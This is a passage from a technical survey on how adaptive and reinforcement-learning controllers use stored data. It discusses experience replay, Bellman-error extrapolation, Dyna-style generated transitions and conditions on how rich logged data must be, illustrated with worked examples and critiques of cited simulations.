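Selection takes extra computation because every candidate requires a singular value calculation for each slot. In *Asymptotically-Stable Adaptive-Optimal Control Algorithm with Saturating Actuators and Relaxed Persistence of Excitation*, Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha judge this too computationally demanding, so they record at equal intervals and stop when the stack reaches full rank. This satisfies their theorem but may leave the smallest eigenvalue tiny. Li and colleagues select by the smallest eigenvalue until the weights settle, then keep recent records so the learner can detect changes in the plant.

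A large singular value does not guarantee good data. *Observer-Side Parameter Estimation For Adaptive Control* (2017) warns that records made with a faulty state estimate can look rich in information, and a rule that selects records for variety may then favor them.

### From unknown forces to unknown values

Value learning fits the same mould, because the Bellman equation is linear in the weights of the value function when the policy is fixed. Modares, Lewis and Naghibi-Sistani (2014), in *Integral Reinforcement Learning and Experience Replay for Adaptive Optimal Control*, applied stored data to a plant with limited inputs and partly unknown dynamics. Their controller has two parts, a critic that estimates the value function and an actor that chooses the input. The critic uses the Bellman equation in integral form, here for a cost without discounting:

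$$V(x(t-T))-V(x(t))=\int_{t-T}^{t}\text{cost}\;d\tau$$

If $V(x)=W^{\top}\phi(x)$, the regressor is the change in the features $\phi$ over the interval, and the measurement is the accumulated cost. The learner can take both from the log without a model of the plant's drift dynamics. Modares and colleagues replay these records alongside the current one and show that a check on the richness of the stored data can replace persistence of excitation. If the data pass this check, their controller converges to a near-optimal one.

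Vamvoudakis and colleagues assume a fully known plant, so they can state the result in more detail. Their regressor, $\omega$, is the rate at which the critic's features change along the plant's path. The critic corrects the current Bellman error and all stored ones, each divided by $(1+\omega^{\top}\omega)^2$ so that a single large record cannot dominate. If the stack contains as many independent regressors as the critic has weights, the earlier proof applies. Errors in approximating the value function add a disturbance, so the proof alone shows only that the weights reach a neighbourhood of the ideal ones. Li and colleagues, who use a similar law, bound the radius of this neighbourhood by the size of the disturbance divided by the smallest eigenvalue. A stack with a small smallest eigenvalue therefore makes learning slower and its result less accurate.

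Vamvoudakis and colleagues add a correction to the control input to remove the remaining error, and prove that the state and both sets of weights then converge to their targets. The critic's learning gain must exceed a threshold that rises as the smallest eigenvalue falls. They warn that high gains can cause rapid oscillation in the control signal and reduce the system's tolerance for delays, so a weak stack, which requires a higher gain, can make the controller harder to run safely.

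Their derivation treats each stored equation as one that the optimal weights satisfy, apart from approximation error. This assumption needs care when the stored inputs are old, because it holds exactly only if the recorded input was optimal for that state. With a quadratic cost, any other input $u$ leaves an extra term $(u-u^*)^{\top}R\,(u-u^*)$, where $u^*$ is the optimal input and $R$ is the weight on inputs in the cost. This term remains until the record is removed from the stack.

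Suppose a learner on the scalar plant fits only $V(x)=px^2$ and treats each record as if it came from the controller it wants to evaluate. The step at −0.5 gives $p=2.451$, the step at −0.7 gives 1.987 and the step at −0.9 gives 1.989. Each is the correct value for a different controller, and the optimal value is 1.952. The learner of $Q$ avoided this problem because $Q$ takes the action as an argument. If the dynamics are known, a learner can also avoid it by recomputing a stored equation with the present controller's action. The offline version of Li and colleagues' method makes this possible by storing the terms of the model at a grid of simulated states. The record then comes from calculation rather than experience, which is the principle of Bellman-error extrapolation.

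Vamvoudakis and colleagues simulate a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, with the input limited to 0.1 in either direction. With stored data, the three critic weights settled in almost 5 seconds. Without stored data, the weights took about 20 seconds to reach the same values under strong sinusoidal probing that lasted 40 seconds, and they quickly reached different values under weak probing that lasted 20 seconds. The weak signal let the state reach zero before the weights were right, after which the regressor was zero and learning stopped. These results support the claim that replay makes better use of a short disturbance. They are weaker evidence of optimality, because the saturated problem has no known closed-form solution and the "optimal" weights in the comparison are the ones the replay method itself found.

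### Replay adds no new directions

Replay can only preserve information already in the stored transitions. A second copy of a record adds another multiple of the same matrix $\varphi_j\varphi_j^{\top}$ to $\Omega$, which increases the weight of a direction the stack already covers and leaves the directions it does not cover at zero. Replaying the transitions under $u=-0.7x$ therefore leaves the scalar learner stuck.

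Kamalapurkar and colleagues object that, in the 2014 work of Modares and colleagues, the records come from the path that the system follows under the learned controller, so that path has to provide the excitation. In general it doesn't, which is why, as they point out, the 2014 simulations added a probing signal. Vamvoudakis and colleagues also added one for the first second of each run, because their stack started empty. The demonstrations therefore show that exploration can stop early, which is a narrower claim than "learning without exploration".

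Even the narrower claim has practical value, because permanent noise adds to the cost of every step. If the agent in the scalar example instead had to create the two missing records itself, with one step at −0.5 and one at −0.9 from a gap of 1, the detours would add about 0.24 to its total cost, and only once. On a noisy plant it would need more than one record at each setting, but the added cost would still be finite.

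An agent that is not allowed to take exploratory actions must get varied data some other way. Kamalapurkar and colleagues, whose method uses a stack of stored data to identify the plant, list several ways to fill it. The data can come from a previous run, or from a different stabilizing controller that runs until the rank condition holds. If neither is available, the system's own early movement may be varied enough over a finite period. In their simulations, the stack filled without a probing signal while the system moved from its starting point towards the target.

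Some of these sources can still involve exploration. The log of an older controller requires no extra exploration if that controller ran the plant because it was the best one available. But if an engineer switches to it today to fill the stack, its actions are effectively exploratory. Early movement requires no extra exploration if the plant has to start up anyway, though one start-up may not excite every direction.

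Sometimes the engineer can collect the records where mistakes do little harm. *Online Approximate Optimal Station Keeping of a Marine Craft* (2017) considers a vessel that must hold its position in a current, where an excitation signal would push it off station. The method instead uses a stack of data recorded in advance, possibly in a pool. The pool needs no current, because a current affects the dynamics only through the vessel's velocity relative to the water, and the vessel can produce the same relative velocities by moving. This still involves exploration, but only before deployment.

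*Concurrent Learning Based Adaptive Control of Euler Lagrange Systems* (Zergeroglu, Tatlicioglu and Obuz, 2022) considers mechanical systems that have to follow a known path. Its regressor depends on the desired motion instead of the measured one, so the designer can form a sufficiently rich initial stack from the plan. The variation must then come from the planned path instead of the machine's early behaviour, and any direction the path does not cover will also be missing from the stack. An abrupt change in the plant can also supply variation. *Concurrent learning adaptive control for linear switched systems* (De La Torre, Chowdhary and Johnson, 2013) shows that when a linear system switches between different dynamics, the recorded data eventually meet the rank condition after the switch without extra excitation from the command signal.

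Whether an older controller's log is usable depends on the algorithm. *The Role of Identification in Data-driven Policy Iteration* (2024) compares two ways to improve a linear controller from data. The direct method estimates values from transitions. In the form analysed, it needs fresh data from the latest controller, with added excitation, before each revision. For a plant with 20 state variables and one input, the size of Bradtke's beam, each batch must contain at least 420 steps. The indirect method fits a model and calculates values from it. It can use data from any stabilizing controller and revise the controller after a single step, but it also needs varied data to find the right model. The scalar example shows that a direct method can also use old transitions, as long as it estimates $Q$ and recomputes the next action.

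Work from 2026 uses stored data widely, but without a common practice. *Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Saturated Nonlinear Multi-Agent Systems Under FDI Attacks* (2026) adopts replay because persistent excitation is generally impractical for vehicles that must hold a formation, and it requires the stack to become rich within a finite learning period. *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) makes a similar assumption and notes that the stored directions remain available when the trajectory loses excitation near its target. Both theorems assume a rich stack, which the algorithms do not guarantee. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), which combines human and automatic control, claims bounded critic errors only where the rank condition and the other assumptions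 of the borrowed theorem hold.

Other designers still use probing noise. The method in *Online Approximate Dynamic Programming within Linear Model Validity Regions* (2026) adds a known probing input while it learns and subtracts the input's direct effect from the measured motion, so that the Bellman error corresponds to the controller without the noise. It pauses the critic's updates while the system recovers from an excursion, and assumes persistent excitation over the remaining time. The subtraction keeps the noise from biasing the estimate, but the plant still receives the noisy input.

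In a least-squares problem with fixed regressors, a learner can discard the history stack and keep only two running sums, $\sum\varphi_j\varphi_j^{\top}$ and $\sum\varphi_j y_j$. These contain everything it needs from the stored transitions, and their size depends on the number of parameters, not the length of the history. In *Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Optimal Control of Unknown LTI System*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) present a composite policy iteration for unknown linear plants that replaces stored historical data with quantities calculated online. The method needs neither persistence of excitation nor the usual initial stabilizing controller, but it still requires interval excitation, meaning that the data must be sufficiently varied over some finite stretch of time. Their evidence comes from simulations.

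## Can a learned model supply the missing experience?

A history stack covers only the states and actions the plant has already produced. If the agent could predict what the plant would do elsewhere, it could calculate the missing records. On the scalar plant $x'=1.2x+u$, an agent given the effect of the input needs only one transition to find the growth factor. It can then calculate, without any controller having to take the step, that an input of −0.5 from a gap of 1 would lead to a gap of 0.7 at a cost of 1.25. In the earlier example, that record came from an old controller.

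Kamalapurkar, Walters and Dixon (2013), in *Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation*, built a learning controller on this idea and proved that it is stable. Their method, Bellman-error extrapolation, uses a learned model to compute the Bellman error at states the system has not visited. Kamalapurkar and colleagues refined the analysis and added two simulations in a 2016 paper.

### How the extrapolation works

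The plant runs in continuous time and follows $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$. The drift $f$ describes how the state moves without any input, and $g$ describes the effect of the input. The plant incurs cost at the rate $x^{\top}Qx+u^{\top}Ru$. For an estimated value function $\hat V$ and a policy $\hat u$, the Bellman error at a state $x$ is

$$\delta(x)=\nabla\hat V(x)\left[f(x)+g(x)\hat u(x)\right]+x^{\top}Qx+\hat u(x)^{\top}R\,\hat u(x)$$

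The first term is the rate at which the estimated future cost changes as the state moves. The other two together are the rate at which the plant incurs cost now. If $\hat V$ is correct for the policy, the sum is zero, because the future cost falls exactly as fast as the plant incurs it. An agent that knows $f$ and $g$ can evaluate the formula at any $x$, whether or not the plant is there.

Kamalapurkar and colleagues assume that the agent knows $g$ but not the drift $f$, which they write as $f(x)=Y(x)\theta$. Here $Y$ contains known functions and $\theta$ contains unknown constants such as friction coefficients. Concurrent learning estimates $\theta$ from a stack of recorded states, inputs and rates of change. The critic is $\hat V(x)=\hat W_c^{\top}\sigma(x)$, with $L$ features in $\sigma$. The actor computes the input from a separate copy of the weights, $\hat W_a$, so the Bellman error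 is linear in the critic's weights and the critic can use least squares.

Before the run, the designer picks $N$ states $x_1,\dots,x_N$, usually a grid around the target. The learner then does the following continuously:

1. It updates the model from the stack.
2. At each grid point, it computes the input the current policy would choose, the motion the model predicts and the resulting Bellman error $\hat\delta_i$.
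3. It adjusts the critic to reduce these errors and the error at the real state.
4. It moves the actor's weights towards the critic's.
5. It applies the actor's input to the plant, with no added noise.

The critic's update is

$$\dot{\hat W}_c=-\Gamma\left[\eta_{c1}\,\frac{\hat\delta}{\rho}\,\omega+\frac{\eta_{c2}}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\hat\delta_i}{\rho_i}\,\omega_i\right],\qquad \omega_i=\sigma'(x_i)\left[Y(x_i)\hat\theta+g(x_i)\hat u(x_i)\right]$$

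The regressor $\omega_i$ is the rate at which the features would change at $x_i$, and $\omega$ is the same quantity at the real state. The factor $\rho=1+\nu\,\omega^{\top}\Gamma\omega$ stops large regressors from dominating. $\Gamma$ is a matrix of gains that the learner adjusts as it goes, and the two constants $\eta$ weight the real and the calculated errors.

When the plant comes to rest, $\omega$ goes to zero, but the regressors at the grid points do not. The critic can therefore keep learning about states that the plant has left or never reached. The method also avoids stale inputs, because the agent recomputes every error with its current policy.

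### What the theorem guarantees

The critic needs the grid points to cover every direction in the space of features, at all times:

$$\underline c=\frac1N\,\inf_{t}\;\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\omega_i\omega_i^{\top}}{\rho_i}\right)>0$$

A designer can't guarantee this condition beforehand, because the regressors depend on estimates that change during the run. Kamalapurkar and colleagues suggest choosing many more points than features and computing the eigenvalue online. This check can't show that the condition will continue to hold. That limitation matters less than it did for persistence of excitation, because the regressors at fixed points stop changing once the estimates settle.

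If the condition holds, the stack is adequate and the gains are large enough, the theorem establishes that the state and the errors in both sets of weights are uniformly ultimately bounded, meaning they eventually come within a fixed distance of zero and stay there. The proof adds the optimal value of the state to weighted squares of the estimation errors and shows that this total falls whenever the combined error exceeds a certain radius. It doesn't show that the error shrinks to zero inside that radius.

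Part of the radius comes from features that can't represent the value function exactly, and part from errors in the model. Another part comes from the actor's update rule and would remain even with perfect features and a perfect model. With inexact features and fixed gains, the radius given by the formulas grows in proportion to $1/\underline c$ as $\underline c$ becomes small.

### Two simulations

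The first simulation uses a plant with two state variables that drifts away from its target when left alone. Its optimal value function is $0.5x_1^2+x_2^2$, so the correct weights on the features $(x_1^2,x_1x_2,x_2^2)$ are $(0.5,0,1)$. The learner started from the weights $(1,1,1)$, which already stabilized the plant. It recorded 30 points as the state moved towards the target and evaluated the Bellman error on a 5 by 5 grid. The controller added no probing signal, yet within 10 seconds the state reached the target, and the four unknown drift constants and all the weights converged to their true values.

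This result is better than the theorem guarantees, and the theorem may not apply to the run. One of its conditions implies that $\eta_{c2}/3$ must exceed $\eta_{a1}/(2\underline c)$, where $\eta_{a1}$ sets how fast the actor follows the critic. The printed gains are $\eta_{c2}=15$ and $\eta_{a1}=100$, so $\underline c$ would have to be above 10, but the plotted eigenvalue falls below 0.1. The run can still succeed because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its success is then evidence only about this plant and does not demonstrate the theorem.

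The second simulation is harder, with two positions and two velocities, ten features and a grid of 81 points. The true weights are unknown, so Kamalapurkar and colleagues compared the final policy's behaviour with a numerically computed optimal path. The states and inputs matched closely, but the plotted smallest eigenvalue, which must stay above zero, is of order $10^{-11}$.

An eigenvalue of $10^{-11}$ satisfies the condition but guarantees only very slow convergence. The calculated errors correct the critic's weakest direction at a rate of about $\eta_{c2}\,\Gamma\,\underline c$. With $\eta_{c2}=30$ and the starting gain of 1,000, this is $3\times10^{-7}$ per second, so halving an error in that direction would take about 27 days, while the plots of the weights cover 50 seconds. The model's stack has a similar weakness, with a smallest eigenvalue of around $10^{-8}$. At the printed gains,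 the stored data alone would take about 5 to 15 days to halve the slowest part of the model error.

Something else must therefore explain why the policy was good. The data from the real path may have supplied much of the correction while the plant was moving. The policy may also be insensitive to the directions that the grid covers badly. Three of the ten features involve only positions. In such a mechanical system, the input acts directly only on velocities, so the weights on those three features don't affect the input. The eigenvalue also depends on the units and the size of the grid, so a small value doesn't by itself prove that the points were badly chosen. Its ratio to the largest eigenvalue would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give it.

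*Efficient model-based reinforcement learning for approximate online optimal* (2015) states that the number of fixed points needed to keep $\underline c$ positive grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with three points per axis has 81 points for four variables and about 3.5 billion for the 20 variables of Bradtke's beam. A full grid isn't always necessary. A quadratic value function of 20 variables has 210 weights, so 210 well-chosen points could be enough. The 2015 paper instead uses a single imaginary point that keeps moving through the state space along a path with enough different frequencies. In effect, the designer adds the probing signal to a simulated state rather than to the plant.

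Recent work on safe control still uses the method. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extrapolates along chosen trajectories for plants whose state the controller has to estimate. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (2026) combines extrapolation with a barrier function and lets the designer choose new imaginary states at every moment. The measure of a good choice is again a smallest eigenvalue.

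### The need for varied data moves to the model

The agent can't learn anything about the real plant from the imaginary points that the model doesn't already contain. The model's information comes from the stack and the designer's assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the designer knows $g$, the effect of the input, which is what a greedy agent's log shows least well. In the scalar example, records under one fixed controller could not separate the growth factor from the effect of the input. Knowing $g$ supplies the information that an exploratory action would have revealed. In some machines $g$ can be calculated from masses and dimensions, but in the cooling plant of Luo and colleagues, the old log did not show how the set points affected energy use.

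A model with the wrong $g$ can fit the log perfectly and still produce a worse controller. Suppose the engineer believes that one unit of input moves the gap by only half a unit. The records under $u=-0.7x$ then imply a growth factor of 0.85, and the model $x'=0.85x+0.5u$ reproduces all of them. The best controller for this model is $u=-0.556x$, but its control cost on the real plant is about 13 per cent higher than that of the controller it replaces. The new transitions would reveal the mistake, because they would imply a growth factor of 0.92 rather than 0.85, but only after the plant has run on the worse controller.

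The second assumption is that $Y$ contains the right functions. If the real plant has a kind of friction that $Y$ omits, no choice of $\theta$ makes the model correct, and the errors can be largest at grid points far from the data. The third assumption is that the stack satisfies its rank condition. Its records can come from an earlier run, another stabilizing controller or the plant's own early movement. If they come from early movement, the agent has to use a modified controller until the condition holds.

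The method therefore still needs varied data, but for learning the model instead of the value function. This often helps, partly because a model can have fewer unknowns. In the second simulation, the learner identified four friction coefficients but needed ten value weights. The first simulation had more unknowns in the model, with four drift constants and only three value weights, but the model was still easier to learn in two ways. Each record gives the model one equation per state variable, but gives the critic only one in total. The drift also stays the same when the policy changes, so the same stack can be used for every later policy.

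Designers who don't know the right functions can use a neural network, but they lose some of this advantage. In *Lyapunov-based adaptive deep system identification for approximate dynamic programming*, Makumi, Patil and Dixon (2025) learn the drift with a deep network and adjust all its layers while the plant runs, though the effect of the input must still be known. Earlier methods that learned from stored data could identify only the last layer, because a network's output is not linear in its inner weights. The new method does not use a stack, and it again needs persistence of excitation to guarantee that the weights converge to a neighbourhood of their ideal values. Without that condition, a damping term still keeps the errors bounded, but strong damping makes the estimates less accurate.

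Makumi and colleagues tested the method on the same two-variable plant as the first simulation. The error in the estimated drift was 2.407, compared with 4.800 for an earlier method that retrained the inner layers only occasionally, and the state settled in about 3 seconds instead of 7. They tracked the drift error during the run, so it mainly shows how well the network fits the states the plant visited, while extrapolation also requires a good fit at other states.

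### Replay and generated transitions in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have used models in a similar way since 1990, when Richard Sutton introduced Dyna. A Dyna agent learns from real transitions, fits a model to them, and uses the model to generate extra transitions for the same learning rule. Most such agents explore, so their results show how well generated data work when the agent can also collect real data to correct the model's errors.

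*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) compares model-generated transitions with replay. If a model reproduces every recorded transition perfectly and the agent queries it only at recorded state-action pairs, the updates are the same as those from replay. An imperfect model used this way should therefore do no better than replay. A model becomes useful when the agent queries it at state-action pairs absent from the log, but those predictions can't be checked against the log.

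Generated transitions can also make learning unstable. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that temporal-difference learning with linear features is stable when the learner replays whole episodes uniformly, but can diverge when it takes states from the log and next states from a model. In their example, the learner estimates the values of two states as $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct answer is $w=0$. The discount factor is 0.99, and each step leads to either state with equal probability. From the first state, the discounted estimate of what follows is $0.99\times1.5w=1.485w$. This is further from zero than $w$, so the update moves $w$ away from zero. Updates at the second state move it back. If the first state makes up more than about 68 per cent of the sampled states, its updates outweigh those at the second, and $w$ grows without limit even with a perfect model.

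Uniform replay avoids this instability because the states and the transitions between them come from the same data. The proof covers only the evaluation of the policy that produced the log, so it doesn't show that replay is safe for finding a better one. Bellman-error extrapolation avoids the instability because, for a fixed policy, its critic moves directly down the slope of the squared Bellman error. In the two-state example, $w$ would shrink regardless of how often each state appeared. The designer can therefore choose the grid freely, but the method suits deterministic plants. On a random plant, the square of an error from a single sampled transition includes the noise, which biases the result.

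Van Hasselt and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 26 Atari video games. The model-based agent, SimPLe, used about 100,000 real interactions and 15.2 million generated transitions. A replay agent matched its median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25 per cent ahead at 100,000, with 3.2 million replayed transitions. The replay agent did better on 17 of the games. This 2019 comparison covered only two agents, and models have improved since, but it shows that generating more data doesn't always beat reusing real data.

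More recent results are mixed. In *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (2025), the model is a short equation whose terms an algorithm selects from a library of candidates. With 800 generated rollouts added to its real data, the agent reached the required reward in 180 episodes. Without them, it took longer but ended at nearly the same reward. *Counter-Dyna* (2026), which applies the approach to heating and cooling in buildings, notes that short rollouts are generally better because the model's errors accumulate with each step.

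Short rollouts don't remove model bias, the systematic error that a model passes on to the values learned from it. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) studied Model-Based Policy Optimization, a widely used Dyna-style algorithm. The algorithm had done no better than a random initial policy on seven simulated control tasks, although the same learner made progress on most of them without generated data. Their experiments used single-step rollouts, so error accumulating over multiple steps could not be the cause.

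Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found two causes. First, the network predicted the reward together with the change in state, and because the two differed in scale, it learned the reward badly. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand, it predicted rewards close to zero when the real ones were clearly positive. Because generated transitions made up 95 per cent of the training data, the critic then learned values that were far too low. Second, predicting the change in state instead of the next state made the model much less certain. When they rescaled the targets and had the network predict the next state directly, the algorithm beat the version without generated data on five of the seven tasks, but neither change was enough alone.

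Two variants that filter, penalize or reject generated transitions when the model is uncertain failed on the humanoid task until they received the same repairs. The unrepaired model's one-step error had looked low, but its predictions for alternative actions were unreliable. Such a fault would be harder to detect for an agent that takes no exploratory actions, because its test transitions contain the same narrow range of actions as its training data.

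## How rich must the stored data be?

How varied an agent's log must be depends on the task and on what the designer assumes, whether the agent fits a model or a value function. Control engineers usually assume a known structure, such as a linear plant, and measure variety by the directions that the recorded regressors cover. Learning theorists assume less about the system, so they compare the states and actions in the log with those that a policy would produce.

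### Rank, eigenvalues and growth

Finite excitation applies the test for persistence of excitation to a single time window:

$$\int_{\tau}^{\tau+T}\varphi(t)\,\varphi(t)^{\top}dt\;\succeq\;\delta I\qquad\text{for some }\tau$$

That window may already lie in the past, so an operator can compute the integral. The rank condition is the equivalent for separate records, which can come from different days or different controllers. For a linear plant with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, write it as

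$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}X_-\\U_-\end{bmatrix}=n+m$$

The columns of $X_-$ are recorded states, and the columns of $U_-$ are the inputs applied in those states. If the data contain no noise, this condition holds if and only if just one plant fits the log.

A full-rank stack can still give poor estimates when the measurements are noisy. If each measurement has an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a least-squares estimate in its worst direction is $\sigma^2/\lambda_{\min}(\Omega)$, where $\Omega$ is again the sum of $\varphi_j\varphi_j^{\top}$ over the stack. Both stacks of old transitions from the scalar plant had full rank, but their smallest eigenvalues were $3.7\times10^{-4}$ and $2.1\times10^{-9}$. If the cost meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.001, the worst-direction error has a standard deviation of 0.05 for the first stack and about 22 for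 the second. The true weights lie between 3 and 5, so the second stack is useless with that meter.

An agent that keeps recording has a growing stack, and it can ask whether its estimates will eventually become correct. Lai and Wei answered this in 1982 for least squares with random noise, allowing the regressors to depend on past noise, as they do under feedback. Let $\lambda_{\min}(N)$ and $\lambda_{\max}(N)$ be the extreme eigenvalues of $\Omega$ after $N$ records. The estimates converge to the truth if

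$$\lambda_{\min}(N)\to\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\log\lambda_{\max}(N)}{\lambda_{\min}(N)}\to0$$

and the squared error is at most of the order of that ratio. This is a much weaker demand than persistence of excitation, which makes $\lambda_{\min}$ grow in proportion to $N$. Suppose random disturbances keep the scalar plant moving, so that $\lambda_{\max}$ grows in proportion to $N$. The weakest direction then only has to gather information faster than $\log N$. Probing noise whose variance falls as $1/\sqrt t$ adds up to about $2\sqrt N$, which is enough, although its average cost per step falls to zero. Noise whose variance falls as $1/t$ adds up to only about $\log N$ and just misses the condition. An operator can plot the ratio, but no finite log proves that it will go on falling.

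### Some tasks need less than a full model

Full rank, a large eigenvalue and the Lai–Wei condition all concern recovering every parameter. Van Waarde and colleagues instead ask whether the data suffice for a particular task. They call the data informative for a task if a single controller accomplishes it on every plant that fits the log.

The log of the scalar plant under $u=-0.7x$ fails the rank condition, but every plant $x'=ax+bu$ that fits the log has $a-0.7b=0.5$, so this controller halves $x$ at each step on all of them. The log is therefore informative for stabilization, although here it only confirms that the controller works, which the operator has already seen.

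Van Waarde and colleagues give a less obvious example with two state variables, one input and a plant that is unstable without input. The log contains only two steps. An input of −1 took the state from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,1)$, and a second input of −1 took it to $(-0.25,1)$. Identifying the plant requires data of rank three, but the log has rank two, so two of the plant's parameters remain free. The rule $u=-x_1-0.5x_2$ still stabilizes every plant consistent with the log. It reproduces both recorded inputs, so the recorded next states are the ones the plant would reach under the rule. Every other state is a weighted sum of the two recorded starting states, and because the plant and the rule are linear, its next state is the same weighted sum of the recorded next states. The log therefore fully determines how the plant behaves under this rule, and that behaviour is stable.

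By the same reasoning, in the general case the recorded states must span the state space, and some combination of the recorded steps must give a stable system. In symbols, $X_-$ must have a right inverse $X_-^{\dagger}$ for which $X_+X_-^{\dagger}$ is stable, where $X_+$ holds the next states. The controller is then $K=U_-X_-^{\dagger}$. With exactly $n$ independent records, only one such combination exists, and it gives a stable system only by chance. More records with more varied inputs give many combinations to choose from.

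Finding the optimum takes more data because the agent has to compare its rule with rules that the log does not contain. The scalar log shows that the rule $u=-0.7x$ has a cost of $1.987x^2$ on every plant that fits the log. On one of those plants, $x'=0.993x+0.705u$, no controller does better. On another, $x'=-0.714u$, doing nothing brings the gap $x$ to zero in one step and costs only $x^2$. The present controller may therefore be optimal or cost almost twice the minimum, and more records of the same kind would not narrow this range. Van Waarde and colleagues prove that, apart from a degenerate case in which doing nothing is optimal, data are informative for linear-quadratic regulation only if they also identify the plant. This justifies the strong data requirements of methods that seek an optimal linear controller.

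Stabilization may need only slightly fewer records than identification. Bradtke's beam, with 20 state variables and one input, needs at least 21 transitions for identification and could need only 20 for stabilization. The difference still matters because the direction missing from the data can be the one that only a departure from the current rule would supply. The easier condition for stabilization also depends on measuring the whole state. Van Waarde and colleagues show that stabilization again requires full identification if only some outputs are measured and the recorded inputs are independent of one another. Their 2019 results assume noise-free data. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023), a review, covers later work and interprets the design problem as robust control, since a single controller must work for a whole set of possible plants.

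A task between stabilization and optimality is to make the plant imitate a reference model, $\dot x_m=A_mx_m+B_mr$, where $r$ is a command. Wang, Baldi and van Waarde (2026), in *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence*, combine earlier records with data from the running system. Let $X$ hold the recorded states and $X^{D}$ their rates of change, both after the same filtering, which avoids measuring the rates directly. Their requirement is an image condition, the image of a matrix being the set of all weighted sums of its columns:

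$$\operatorname{im}\begin{bmatrix}I&0\\A_m&B_m\end{bmatrix}\subseteq\operatorname{im}\begin{bmatrix}X\\X^{D}\end{bmatrix}$$

Every pair of state and rate of change that the reference model can produce must be a weighted sum of recorded pairs. This condition is easy to check because the designer chose the reference model and the recorded pairs are in the log.

The image condition is weaker than full rank. Suppose a room has one temperature and two coolers, the reference model has one command, and the second cooler stayed off throughout the log. The rank condition needs three independent directions, one for the temperature and one for each cooler, but the data contain only two. The image condition needs only pairs of temperature and rate of change that span a plane, which the first cooler alone can provide. The controller can then follow the reference model using the first cooler, without learning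 what the second does. Wang, Baldi and van Waarde prove that, without noise, full rank implies the image condition whenever exact imitation is possible. The converse is guaranteed only if $B_m$ has rank $m$, so that the reference model has as many independent commands as the plant has inputs. Their simulated aircraft has two inputs and a $B_m$ of rank two, so noise-free data that met the image condition would also identify the aircraft. With noise, the controller converges only to an approximate match.

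### Does the log cover what a policy would do?

When the plant is nonlinear, an agent cannot assume that it can predict the effect of one setting from the effects of others. Learning theorists treat the log as a sample from a distribution $\mu$ over states and actions, and measure how well $\mu$ covers the states and actions that a policy visits.

Feature coverage is closest to the conditions from control. For a value function that is linear in $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, it requires

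$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\mathbb E_{\mu}\left[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)^{\top}\right]\right)\ge\lambda_0>0$$

which an operator can estimate from the log. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the largest possible value is $1/d$. Much theory for agents that collect their own data assumes this for the data of every policy, a condition that Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage*, list under the name "uniformly excited feature". The scalar plant violates it under every fixed linear controller, so a greedy agent cannot count on it.

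Concentrability compares probabilities instead of directions. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a constant $C_{\text{conc}}$ such that

$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C_{\text{conc}}\qquad\text{for all }s,a$$

for every distribution $\nu$ that some policy could produce at some time step. Suppose the cooling log contains the colder water setting on 2 per cent of hot afternoons, and a new policy would use it on all of them. If hot afternoons are equally common under both, the ratio is 50. If the log never contains the setting, the ratio is infinite.

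Covering all policies is demanding in a plant with many controls. $C_{\text{conc}}$ cannot be smaller than the number of actions, because in each state at least one action makes up no more than an equal share of the logged choices, and some policy always picks that action. The controller of Luo and colleagues set 12 quantities. If each had only three levels, there would be $3^{12}=531{,}441$ actions, so $C_{\text{conc}}$ would be at least that large however the engineers had gathered the data.

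Single-policy concentrability bounds the ratio for one comparison policy, usually the optimal one. This suits a log from competent operators, who may have visited most of the states and actions a good policy needs and few others. As Liu and colleagues note, methods that rely on it avoid poorly covered states and actions or estimate their values pessimistically. A log from one fixed rule covers that rule well, but the ratio is infinite for a policy that acts differently in the states that policy visits. An operator can't compute either kind of concentrability from the log alone, since $\nu$ depends on how the plant would respond to a policy that has not run.

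Yet three old controllers were enough to evaluate and improve the scalar plant's controller, even though the improved one, $-0.798x$, never appeared in the log and its concentrability ratio is infinite. A measure that Liu and colleagues take from earlier work explains this. It asks only whether the data would expose the errors that the agent's value functions can make:

$$C_\pi=\max_{f}\frac{\left|\mathbb E_{\pi}[\delta_f]\right|}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[\delta_f^2]}}$$

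Here $\delta_f$ is the Bellman error of a candidate value function $f$. The numerator averages this error over the states and actions of policy $\pi$, and the denominator averages it over the log. If every Bellman error is linear in the features, then $C_\pi\le\sqrt{\bar\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\bar\phi}$, where $\bar\phi$ is the policy's average feature vector and $\Lambda$ is the matrix from the feature-coverage condition. As in that condition, the bound depends on which feature directions the log covers. For the policy $-0.798x$ at a gap of 1, the bound is about 1.5 when the log holds the ratios −0.5, −0.7 and −0.9, and about 200 when it holds −0.69, −0.70 and −0.71.

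### Good coverage and a correct value class can still fail

Ordinary regression can learn from a moderate number of examples if the data cover the features and the class of candidate functions contains the true one, an assumption called realizability. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that these two assumptions are not enough for learning values from a fixed log. Even if the values of every policy are exactly linear in the features and the smallest eigenvalue has its largest possible value, $1/d$, the number of samples needed to evaluate a policy can grow as $(d/2)^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps.

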